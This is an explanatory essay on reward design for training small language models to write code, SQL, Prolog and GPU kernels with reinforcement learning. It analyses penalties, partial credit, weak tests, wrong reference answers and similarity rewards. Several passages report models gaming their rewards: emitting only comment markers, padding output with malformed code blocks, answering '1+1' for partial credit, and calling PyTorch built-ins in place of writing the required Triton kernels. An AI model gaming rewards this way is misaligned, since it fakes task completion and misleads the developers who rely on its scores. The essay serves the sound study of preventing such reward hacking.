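Running a model's programs to check them is particularly useful for programming languages with few good examples to imitate, such as Prolog, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the interpreter derives answers from them. In *The Interpreter as Teacher*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve the GSM8K word problems by writing Prolog programs. They needed only the known answer to each problem and no example programs.

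| What happens when the program runs | Score |
|---|---|
| It gives the right answer | +1.0 |
| It gives no answer within five seconds | −0.1 |
| It fails because of a syntax error | −0.5 |
| It gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |

The order of the penalties is odd because, on a hard problem, an endless loop would score better on average than a real attempt. A program with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is below the loop's −0.1 whenever q is less than 45%. Pennino and colleagues don't report any model learning to do this, but a developer could easily remove the incentive by giving wrong answers the mildest penalty.

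At first, training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@4 from 81.4% to 67.2% with one worked example in the prompt, and shortened its outputs to about 41 tokens. The researchers blame the KL penalty for holding the model too close to its starting point. They added a point to the reward for reasoning of roughly 90 to 130 tokens, then also removed the penalty.

| Training of the 7B model | Pass@4, no example in the prompt | Pass@4, one example |
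|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| plus length reward | 78.0% | 85.6% |
| plus length reward, without KL penalty | 88.2% | 89.3% |

Removing the KL penalty clearly helped, especially without an example in the prompt. With an example, however, the length reward accounts for most of the recovery. The penalty pulls the model towards its starting state, which does not easily explain why the score fell below its starting value. In the same study, the penalty made almost no difference for Lisp, although the untrained model was no better at Lisp than at Prolog. Without an example in the prompt, ordinary GRPO raised the model's pass@4 in Lisp from 57.2% to 87.0%. Removing the penalty is worth trying when a model's scores fall during training, but it may not be the main fix for outputs that become too short.

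Pennino and colleagues compare their small model's best score of 89.3% with 87.3% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. All three figures are pass@4, but only the small model had been trained on the task, and only it had an example in its prompt. Without the example, it scored 88.2%. That is 0.9 points above the Qwen model, or about 12 of the 1,319 test questions, which is too small a lead to show that either model is better.

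The gains also carried over to a harder version of the problems with two extra reasoning steps, where pass@4 without an example rose from 29.8% to 67.3%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved nothing without an example, even after training, and reached only 13% with one.

### Credit for each stage

A right-or-wrong execution reward is sparse when most programs fail, since a program with a missing bracket and an entirely irrelevant answer both score 0. One remedy is to give partial credit for each step a program completes on the way to passing the tests.

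nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* describes this approach with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OCaml is a strict language whose compiler first checks types, for example that a program never adds a number to a piece of text. The developer found that a pass-or-fail reward gave the model too few successes to learn from, so the final reward gave graded credit for passing the type check, compiling and passing the tests.

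Suppose a staged reward gives a program 0.3 for compiling and 1 for passing all its tests. If two of the four attempts in a GRPO group compile and none passes, a pass-or-fail reward gives all four zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The staged reward gives 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. The two that compile have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to write code that compiles.

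The same credit can discourage more ambitious programs. Suppose a simple but wrong program compiles 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. A more ambitious program passes the tests 10% of the time, compiles but fails them 40% of the time, and otherwise does not compile. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22, so the wrong program earns more. Reducing the credit for compiling to 0.1 reverses the order, with averages of 0.095 and 0.14. The developer at nilenso saw this problem in practice, when the model often kept producing programs that reliably earned middling rewards.

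The model also exploited the reward in cruder ways. One run produced little except comment markers. In another, a bug gave partial credit to badly formed code blocks, and the model filled its output with them. When the model could not write the OCaml, it sometimes apologised in English, because an apology scored the same 0 as a failed attempt. The only way to tell which of these was happening was to read the outputs.

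After training, about seven in ten of the model's programs compiled, up from two in ten. The number of correct solutions rose by less, and many attempts that had failed the type check now compiled but failed their tests. In one example from the project, the untrained model's program for reading exchange rates calls a library function that does not exist. The trained model's version uses real functions but labels every rate "USD-EUR" whatever the input.

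*Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* applies the same idea to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, giving credit for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing some output. It also uses static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to discourage unsafe shortcuts.

Static analysis works poorly as the only reward. *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Skopin and Kotelnikov, May 2026) compares rewards based on unit tests, on a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style), and on both, for models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters trained on short Python problems. With the linter alone, the models tended to write shorter programs, which triggered fewer warnings but were not reliably more correct. The combined reward largely avoided this and raised pass@1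 by up to 13 percentage points.

They also tracked the length of the programs, the severity of the linter's warnings and the types of error that occurred when the code ran. These measurements take little extra work because the sandbox already produces most of them. For instance, a fall in syntax errors with no rise in passed tests suggests that the model is learning the language's syntax but not how to solve the task.

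### Right results from wrong programs

Even a program that passes every check may not do what the user wants. One of the Prolog programs consists of a single fact, `shoe_budget(104).`, and a query for the shoe budget. The interpreter returns 104, which is the right answer. This is fine if the user wants only the number, but the program is useless if the user wants to run it again with different prices, and the reward is the same in both cases.

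Testing a program on several inputs can still miss errors if there are too few tests. Suppose a function should report whether a number is prime, and the tests check that 2 and 7 are prime and 8 is not. A program that accepts 2 and every odd number passes all three tests, even though it wrongly accepts 9. It passes every time the model writes it, so the error doesn't average out over training.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much harm such gaps do. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems from MBPP, a public collection. The first version's reward came from MBPP's own tests, about three per problem, and the second's came from about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

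The small set of tests made the model look 8.4 points better during training than it was. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of them. The other failures may partly reflect quirks in the extra tests. But on new problems, the version trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

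The model had probably not learned to exploit the tests, because the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs and they did not become more common during training. The model could still improve because the small set of tests rewarded nearly all correct programs. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results. This is reassuring for a short run on simple problems, but a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the tests.

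Zhang's method for finding weak tests is useful however much harm those tests turn out to cause. Before training, it samples 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Problems with more of these programs tended to have more false rewards later, with a correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, a more aggressive check that feeds the scoring program many varied outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts.

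Developers can also write better tests by studying the programs that pass the existing ones. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this over several rounds, using the behaviour of candidate programs to generate harder tests. The harder tests lowered measured pass@1 from 43.8% to 31.2%, eliminating more than a quarter of the apparent successes. Training on the resulting problems improved a 4-billion-parameter model by an average of 4.2 points on four benchmarks. The harder tests may account for only part of that gain, which reflects the whole training process.

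### Queries that match by coincidence

Usually the only test of a database query is whether it returns the same result as the reference query on one example database. In an example from Zhu and Choi, the reference calculates a customer's average order value, while the model's query averages the prices of the individual items. If the customer has placed two single-item orders, for £10 and £20, both queries return £15. If the £20 order instead contained two £10 items, the reference would still return £15, but the model's query would return £10.

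VeriEQL is a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. During 300 steps of training, it refuted between 28.8% and 38.4% of the queries that had earned a reward, with an average of 32.8%. The rate did not fall as the model improved.

Zhu and Choi call this the false positive rate, but they calculate it as a share of rewarded queries rather than of wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 queries match the reference result and VeriEQL refutes 23 of those 70. Their rate is 23/70, or 33%. The 30 queries that did not match are also wrong, so 23 of the 53 wrong queries, or 43%, received the reward. Reward precision, as defined above for text checkers, is 47/70, or about 67%.

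The true figure could be higher or lower. VeriEQL checks at most two rows per table, so it misses differences that only appear in larger tables, and it sometimes returns no verdict. It also treats every column as either a whole number or text, so it might refute a query over a difference that real data would never produce.

Because of these limits, Zhu and Choi reduce the reward for a refuted query instead of removing it:

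| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output breaks the required format | −1 |
| The result differs from the reference | 0 |
| The result matches, but VeriEQL refutes the query | 0.8 |
| The result matches, and VeriEQL confirms it or gives no verdict | 1 |

Reducing the reward for a refuted query from 1 to 0.8 has little effect while the model often fails outright, but a large effect once most of its queries return the right result. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the refuted query still has an advantage of +0.77, so training makes it more likely. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, the refuted queries have an advantage of −1, so training makes them less likely.

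They made another change because the model was ignoring notes that often come with questions in BIRD, the public collection they used. One note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model had used a threshold of less than 5. The new prompt told the model to turn each note into a requirement before writing the query and to check the query against the notes at the end. Leaving out either step reduced the reward by 0.1.

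The reward only checks that the required text is present, so the model could fill in both steps and still ignore the notes. In a small trial, the model apparently did use the notes, since ignoring them accounted for 8 of 33 failures before the change and 1 of 23 afterwards.

### Wrong reference queries

The larger problem for Zhu and Choi was that the reference queries were often wrong. Database experts checked about 2,500 randomly chosen questions from BIRD's training set. They corrected the query in 52.1% of cases, the question in 26.2% and the notes in 18.2%. Overall, 61.1% of cases had at least one error.

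One reference query searched for posts with more than 10 likes when the question specified more than 1,000. Another returned only one film when several tied for the most ratings. Others counted the same person more than once because they lacked the keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates. A model trained on the uncorrected data evidently learned this last error, since it used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

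Some questions had no matching rows, so any query that returned an empty table would earn full marks. The experts rewrote these questions so that each had an answer.

A language model could not have done the audit alone. OpenAI's o3 examined each question and was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged, but found only 24.5% of all the errors. The experts also made mistakes, as 16.2% of the first corrections failed a second expert's check.

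Zhu and Choi first applied their training method, ReViSQL, to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the right-or-wrong reward. Training on the corrected questions instead of the original set raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points across four tests. They then trained Kimi K2.6, another very large model, and tested it on two versions of a set of 498 questions, one with corrected questions, notes and reference queries, and one with only the reference queries corrected. The table gives approximate accuracy with one attempt per question.

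| Training of Kimi K2.6 | Only the queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 85% |
| Original data, with the reduced rewards and penalties | 74% | 80% |
| Corrected data, right-or-wrong reward | 89% | 90% |
| Corrected data, with the reduced rewards and penalties | 91% | 94% |

Training on the original data made the model worse than no training, even though that set is 3.8 times as large as the corrected one. Correcting the data made the biggest difference. The more elaborate reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points, which removed 25% and 38% of the remaining errors. That reward introduced the equivalence check and the penalties for skipped notes at the same time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

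The final model matches BIRD's estimate of human accuracy, 92.96%, on the fully corrected questions. On the other version, it does so only with a majority vote among 16 attempts. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a different set of questions. The test also counts a query as correct if its result matches on the example database, so some of the model's successes may be coincidences of the kind VeriEQL detects. The trained Qwen model answered only 37% of questions correctly on a harder collection, so the task is not solved in general.

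Both models are far larger than a small language model, so the exact gains may not carry over. A small model has less prior knowledge of SQL to counteract a wrong reference, so there is no obvious reason to expect wrong references to harm it less.

### Can a better algorithm make up for bad data?

Correcting thousands of examples by hand is expensive, so a training algorithm that worked despite mistakes in the data would be valuable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested five variants of GRPO that might do this. Some correct for biases in the updates, some skip groups of outputs that all have the same score, and some change the limits on each update.

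The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. None of the variants was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same data, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One variant, PGFC, adjusts rewards for the error rate and was even given the true rate, which a developer would not normally know.

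Zhu and Kang trained models with 32 to 685 billion parameters to write database queries, using 600 BIRD questions before and after correcting 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected questions lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the corrected ones. The only remedy they tried on this task, PGFC, did not consistently help.

Earlier studies had reported that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such set and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the rest did about as well as rewarding format alone. The wrong answers had come from the model being trained, which made them easy for it to reproduce. Training on them gave an average reward 149% higher than training on clean data, but the model learned less.

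As the work on text checkers showed, models tolerate randomly reversed rewards much better than a wrong reference, which rewards the same mistake whenever the question comes up. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also flips unit test outcomes at random, and explicitly does not model persistent blind spots.

Wrong references also do more damage than weak tests. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong attempts and refuses a share b of correct ones, the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong attempts is

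$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Gupta and Joshi show that, when a checker's error rates depend only on whether an attempt is correct, the learning signal is multiplied by J, the share of correct attempts accepted minus the share of wrong attempts accepted. If weak tests accept 30% of wrong programs and reject no correct ones, J is 0.7 and training still favours correct programs. If a wrong reference answer causes the checker to reject every correct query and accept the 30% of wrong queries that share its mistake, J is −0.3 and training on that question makes correct queries less likely. This probably explains much of why Zhang's losses were small and those from uncorrected database questions were large, although the models and tasks also differ.

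A developer with limited time should therefore check the reference answers before refining the reward. If half are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain about 25 errors, enough to reveal the problem. A few hundred corrected examples may be more useful than thousands of unchecked ones.

### Checking how the program gets its result

A model can write a program that is correct on every input and still avoid the task, if the task is to write the program in a particular way. For example, a model may be asked to use the language Triton to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Engineers write new kernels to make AI models run faster. But PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already has built-in versions of the common operations, so the model can call one of those instead and the output will match the expected result.

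*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that blocks this shortcut. One check looks for a Triton kernel in the code. Another checks that the code calls the kernel and doesn't leave the main computation to PyTorch functions. A 235-billion-parameter language model then judges whether the kernel performs the required calculation, because some kernels only copy their input or add a constant at the end. The program must also compile and match the PyTorch result on five random inputs. If it fails any of these checks, its correctness reward is 0.

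The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, judged first by comparing outputs alone and then by all the checks. Fused tasks combine several operations.

| Model | Single operations, outputs only | Single operations, all checks | Fused tasks, outputs only | Fused tasks, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton 8B | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
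| TritonRL 8B | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

AutoTriton is an earlier model whose developers used reinforcement learning with weaker checks. It appears to be the best of the four on fused tasks, with a score of 94%, but it genuinely solves only 1% of them. Its starting model could write a valid kernel for 49% of the fused tasks within ten attempts, and this fell to 11% after AutoTriton's specialised training. When Woo and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own method, the figure rose to 86%.

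A model can also learn the shortcut by imitation, before reinforcement learning begins. KernelLLM, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, wrote many invalid kernels, and Woo and colleagues found invalid examples in a public training collection.

The comparison with GPT-OSS depends on the number of attempts. A version of TritonRL trained on more varied inputs solved 88% of the single-operation tasks within ten attempts, compared with 81% for GPT-OSS, but 29% with one attempt, compared with 46%. The version in the table came much closer to GPT-OSS with one attempt, at 44%. A developer might prefer the small model if they can run ten candidates and keep the best, but not if they need a correct kernel on the first attempt.

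The same checks supplied the training reward and the final scores, so TritonRL could have learned to exploit any blind spot in the judging model without lowering its reported accuracy. A different judge, or an expert reading a sample of the kernels, would give stronger evidence.

Fused tasks remained difficult even with the shortcut blocked. TritonRL often wrote part of the calculation in Triton and left the rest to PyTorch, although this earned no reward. Its default training used only single operations, and training on fused tasks instead lowered its score on fused tasks from 23% to 16%. Woo and colleagues suggest that genuine solutions were too rare to provide a useful signal. Once the checks removed the false rewards, many groups probably contained no rewards.

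## Rewards that measure distance from the right answer

A distance-based reward can rank wrong attempts by how far each one is from a known right answer, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do. The developer needs a reference answer or target and has to decide how to measure distance from it for the task.

### What each distance treats as near

| Distance | How to calculate it | What counts as near |
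|---|---|---|
| Edit distance between texts | fewest characters to insert, delete or replace | similar spelling |
| Tree-edit distance between expressions | fewest operations and values to insert, delete or replace | similar structure |
| Numerical error | gap between the result and the target | similar value |
| Overlap between shapes | shared area divided by the area that either shape covers | similar position and outline |
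| Geometric distance | straight line between two points | neighbouring positions |

These distances can disagree about the same attempts. In the number game Countdown, a player combines some given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 3, 8 and 81 and a target of 35, a solution is (81 ÷ 3) + 8. Here are two wrong attempts, with a simple tree distance that compares the expressions position by position and counts the differences:

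| Attempt | Result | Numerical error | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (81 ÷ 3) − 8 | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| (81 + 8) ÷ 3 | 29.67 | 5.33 | 4 |

The first attempt needs only one change, from minus to plus. The second gives a result closer to the right answer, but both operations and two of the three numbers are in the wrong places. A reward based on numerical error would score the second attempt higher, and one based on tree distance would score the first higher.

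A distance can also rank a wrong answer above a right one, as edit distance did with the misspelt database query. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list called `xs`, and the reference is `max(xs)`. The output `min(xs)` returns the smallest number instead, but it is only two character edits from the reference. The output `sorted(xs)[-1]` is correct, because it sorts the list and takes the last item, but it is ten edits away. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives the wrong answer a similarity of 0.71 and the right one 0.29. Tree distance, which compares structure instead of spelling, also ranks the wrong answer higher, because `min(xs)` differs from the reference in a single name.

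The same thing can happen when a model has to click on a screen. If a button is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, a click 12 pixels above its centre misses, while a click 40 pixels to the left of the centre hits. A reward based on distance from the centre gives the miss a higher score. Measuring the distance to the nearest edge, and counting any point inside the button as zero, fixes this.

Overlap has a different weakness, which is that any guess that misses the correct box entirely scores 0, however far away it is. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is a third of the total area covered, so the score is 0.33. At 100 pixels too far, the boxes no longer overlap and the score is 0, the same as at 1,000 pixels. Overlap is therefore a sparse reward for a model whose guesses are usually far off. It can also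 miss small details that matter. A square metal plate 100 millimetres wide that lacks its 10-millimetre bolt hole overlaps the correct shape by 99.2%, but it can't be bolted in place.

### Ranking a group of wrong attempts

Suppose a Countdown reward gives 1 for a correct answer and, for a well-formed wrong one,

$$r = 0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + \text{error}}$$

Wrong answers that miss the target by 1, 3, 7 and 15 earn rewards of 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.105, respectively. With a fixed reward of 0.1 for any well-formed wrong answer, they would all earn the same.

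Even a small bonus can do harm, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. The best of the four wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.59, almost as much as a single correct answer would get among three wrong ones. A smaller bonus would give the same result.

An algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation keeps the bonus small. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), for example, only subtracts the average score of the other attempts in the group. The best wrong answer would then have an advantage of 0.03, whereas a correct answer in its place would have 0.89. A developer who wants near misses to count for little should check whether the training software divides by the standard deviation.

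### Which bonuses leave the best strategy unchanged

The risk with any such bonus is that the model settles for being close. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Their theory describes an agent that moves from one state to another, such as a program that edits a file one line at a time. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the file is to a working version. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

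$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ at 1, later rewards count in full.

This kind of bonus is called potential-based shaping, and it never changes which strategy is best. The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. Adding up the bonuses over a whole attempt, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

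$$\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

All attempts at a prompt begin in the same state. If every ending also has the same potential, normally set to zero, the total bonus is the same for every attempt, so it cannot make one strategy better than another.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the developer knows something more about the task, any other form of added reward could make a worse strategy score highest. Suppose a reward adds points for each edit that brings a file closer to working but subtracts none for edits that move it further away. An agent could then collect unlimited points by repeatedly breaking a line and fixing it. With a potential-based bonus, breaking the line loses exactly as many points as fixing it gains.

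A bonus for a close final answer doesn't have the safe form, because it gives different endings different potentials. Like credit for compiling, it can therefore favour caution over success. In Countdown, for example, a correct answer might earn 1, a near miss 0.40 and an answer far from any solution 0.10. A model that always produces near misses would then average 0.40, while one that is right 30% of the time and otherwise far off would average 0.37.

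The right answer scores higher than any near miss, so a model that could solve every problem reliably would still earn the most by answering correctly. The bonus causes harm when success is uncertain, as it usually is for a small model at the start of training.

The safe kind of bonus, which doesn't alter what the model is being trained to do, has no effect in ordinary GRPO because it adds the same total to every attempt at a prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average. It can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps or turns. With one score per attempt, any bonus that can rank wrong answers also alters what the model is being trained to do, and experiments have to show whether the benefit justifies that change.

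### Two versions of Countdown

Two student projects from a Stanford reinforcement learning course tried distance-based rewards on Countdown. Both trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with RLOO after supervised fine-tuning, and compared their reward with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer.

One project used tree distance. A solver listed every solution to each problem, and a wrong answer d changes from the nearest solution earned 0.1 + 0.5e^(−d/2), which is 0.40 for one change and 0.17 for four. The other project used numerical error, with the formula from the earlier example.

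| Project | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | supervised only | 32.8% | 75.6% |
| Tree distance | plain reward | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| Tree distance | distance-based reward | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| Numerical error | plain reward | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| Numerical error | distance-based reward | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The projects came to opposite conclusions. In the project that used tree distance, the plain reward was better for a single attempt and the distance-based reward was better for several. In the project that used numerical error, the distance-based reward was better for a single attempt and slightly worse for sixteen.

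The students' explanations fit their results. The model trained on tree distance tried a wider range of equations while reasoning, so its sixteen attempts covered more possibilities. The model trained on numerical error began nearly every attempt the same way, and if its usual approach failed on a problem, all sixteen attempts tended to fail.

Neither result is reliable enough to support a conclusion. The tree-distance project ran each experiment once, and its main test had only 50 problems. On a second set of 400 problems, the difference at one attempt almost vanished (28.6% for the plain reward and 28.1% for the distance-based one), while the advantage at sixteen attempts remained, at 3.75 points. The two plain-reward models differ by 16.6 points at one attempt, more than either distance-based reward changed any result. The projects also used different settings, including group size and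 KL penalty, which may matter more than the choice of reward.

The tree-distance project also trained on a harder version with five numbers, where the fine-tuned model solved 0.41% of problems at the first attempt. Training with the plain reward lowered this to 0.16%. The model's average score under this reward stayed at 0.1 throughout, so it had learned only to write well-formed answers. The distance-based reward raised the success rate to 0.98%. These rates are very low and come from 50 problems, but the changes are in the direction that the theory of sparse rewards predicts.

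The model learned to exploit an early version of the tree reward by answering `1+1`, a valid expression that earned some credit for its structure. The student then limited the credit to answers that used the numbers in the problem.

### Repairing code one edit at a time

A distance-based reward can measure more when a model works over several turns, because each turn can move the work closer to the right answer or further from it. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to repair short Python programs over several turns. At each turn, the model adds, deletes or changes one line, or replaces a word, and a tool runs the tests and shows the result. The model has ten turns to fix the program and stop.

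They tried three rewards and ranked them by how well the trained models did, without giving figures:

| Rank | What earns the reward at each turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | the program passes all its tests and did not at the previous turn |
| 2 | the change in the share of tests passed, plus 0.1 times the change in closeness to the reference program |
| 3 | the change in the share of tests passed |

Rewarding only solved tasks worked best, so more detailed feedback isn't always better. But adding edit distance to the reward based on the share of tests passed improved that reward, so the ranking doesn't show that edit distance was harmful. Nobody tried adding it to the reward for solved tasks, so its effect there is unknown.

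Edit distance is probably a poor guide on this task. The faulty programs were another model's failed solutions, and they were on average 136 edits away from the reference, compared with 40 for the artificially damaged programs used in supervised fine-tuning. A program that far from the reference may take a different approach and contain only one mistake, and fixing that mistake might not bring it any closer to the reference.

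The distance bonus is a difference between two turns and the discount factor is 1, so a model gains nothing by breaking a line and mending it. The winning reward lacks this protection. It gives 1 whenever the program goes from failing to passing, and a separate penalty subtracts 0.5 if the model keeps editing a program that already works. As described, a model that fixed the program, broke it and fixed it again would receive 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while one that stopped after the first repair would receive 1. Rainone and colleagues don't report any model doing this. The trained 1-billion-parameter model fixed only 7.8% of programs, so it would rarely have had the chance to discover that repeating a repair increases the reward. A stronger model might discover this, but ending the attempt at the first successful repair would prevent it from exploiting the reward in this way.

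### Partial credit for counting and reordering

The clearest evidence for partial credit comes from a larger model. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of ten tasks that are surprisingly hard for language models, such as counting the letters in a word or writing a sentence of an exact length. They used GRPO to train the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on similar tasks, once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with partial credit.

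The partial credit used a different formula for each kind of task. A count that was off by e earned 1/(1 + e²), so an error of one earned 0.5 and an error of two earned 0.2. A sentence of the wrong length lost credit in proportion to the error, so 38 words instead of 40 earned 0.95. For splitting a word or character into its parts, the credit was the share of the parts that the model got right.

| Training | Tasks on whole words and sentences | Tasks on the parts of words and characters | Average |
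|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 17.4% | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| Partial credit | 25.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

The test gives no partial credit, so these gains mean the model gave more exactly right answers, even though a sentence two words too long or too short earned nearly full marks in training. Nearly all the extra benefit of partial credit came from the tasks on whole words and sentences. The model's score on counting and controlling length rose from 4.9% before training to 27.2% after training with partial credit.

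On one task, training with partial credit left the model's success rate unchanged at 0.17%. The model had to reorder a list of words so that no word stayed next to either of its original neighbours. The reward was 1 minus the share of the original neighbouring pairs that remained, or 0 if the output didn't contain exactly the same words as the input.

That formula gives even a random shuffle of 20 words a high reward, 0.90 on average, because the shuffle leaves only about two of the 19 original pairs together. About one random shuffle in eight would pass the test outright, so a model that succeeds 0.17% of the time is not shuffling the complete list. It is probably dropping or repeating words, which earns 0 however well it arranges the rest, or leaving much of the order unchanged. If dropped words were the main problem, rewarding the share of words kept would have been a better first step.

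### Comparing software patches

Software repair is the largest practical use of distance-based rewards. Public code repositories contain millions of past bug fixes, each with a description of the problem and the patch (the set of changed lines) that a developer wrote to solve it. Comparing the model's patch with the developer's requires only the text, whereas running the tests would mean rebuilding each project's software environment.

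Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used this reward to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A badly formatted patch scores −1. Any other patch scores between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the developer's patch. A standard Python function calculates this similarity as roughly twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two patches. They compared this with a stricter reward that gave 1 for an identical patch and 0 for any other well-formed one. The average stricter reward was still close to zero at the end of training because there are many ways to write a fix. The model trained with the similarity reward repaired more bugs.

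The reward needs to compare patches rather than whole files. If a fix changes two lines in a 1,000-line file, a model that returns the file unchanged matches 99.8% of the correct file.

On a test of 500 real software problems, with the right files supplied and one attempt at each, the results were as follows.

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | Correctly formatted patches | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
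| Untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with patch similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the gain from 5.4% to 34.8% may come from better formatting. Of the correctly formatted patches, 44% worked before training and 36% after reinforcement learning. The untrained model may have got the format right mainly on easier problems, so this drop doesn't mean that training made its repairs worse. Supervised fine-tuning produced correctly formatted patches about as often as reinforcement learning did, so the 5-point lead over it is a better estimate of what the similarity reward added.

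Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, which measures resemblance to the reference patch, may discourage the model from finding a different patch that works equally well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried to solve this by asking a 72-billion-parameter model whether the generated patch does the same thing as the reference patch, and using the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. A patch that leaves the code unchanged scores 0. The comparison used a 14-billion-parameter model, and the table shows the percentage of problems fixed in one attempt.

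| Reward | Right files supplied | Files found by a search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Judged similarity | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Judged similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Every reward helped, and the version that used a judging model scored slightly higher than the others. The researchers also conclude that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable, since ignoring them improved the results. This is plausible because two unrelated patches to the same file will share variable names and punctuation. But the improvement was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is too small to be sure of. Replacing a formula with a judging model also brings back the risk that the model being trained will learn to write patches that the judge overrates.

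The method works in smaller models. With judged similarity as the reward in the last stage of training, the share of problems fixed by the 8-billion-parameter version of *Nemotron-Cascade* rose from 33.3% to 38.5%.

Since then, researchers have mostly treated similarity as a substitute for running the code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution as the main reward for program repair whenever patches can be tested. It recommends similarity for tasks such as repairing security flaws, which often lack reliable tests.

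*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a system for repairing such flaws. The system compares the model's patch with the reference patch by syntax tree as well as by text. It breaks both trees into subtrees and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the model's patch. This measures recall, so on its own it doesn't penalise harmful additions, the same weakness seen in the PowerShell project. The researchers rejected graph edit distance, a more thorough comparison of the programs' structure, because it was too slow to calculate during training.

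*SLMFix* (2025), which trains small models to correct errors in specialised programming languages, limits the influence of similarity in another way. Its reward combines similarity to the reference with a check for valid syntax and types. Passing the check counts for more while most of the model's programs fail it, and the weight shifts to similarity as more of them pass. This avoids spending early training on making broken programs look more like the reference.

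### Is similarity better than a format check?

Any well-formed program resembles the reference to some extent, so a similarity reward partly rewards good form. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison in *Beyond Execution*, where they trained DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model that drafts a whole program and refines it over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The table shows the percentage of problems for which all three sampled programs passed their tests.

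| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code present in the right format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Similarity to the reference (text and syntax tree) | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
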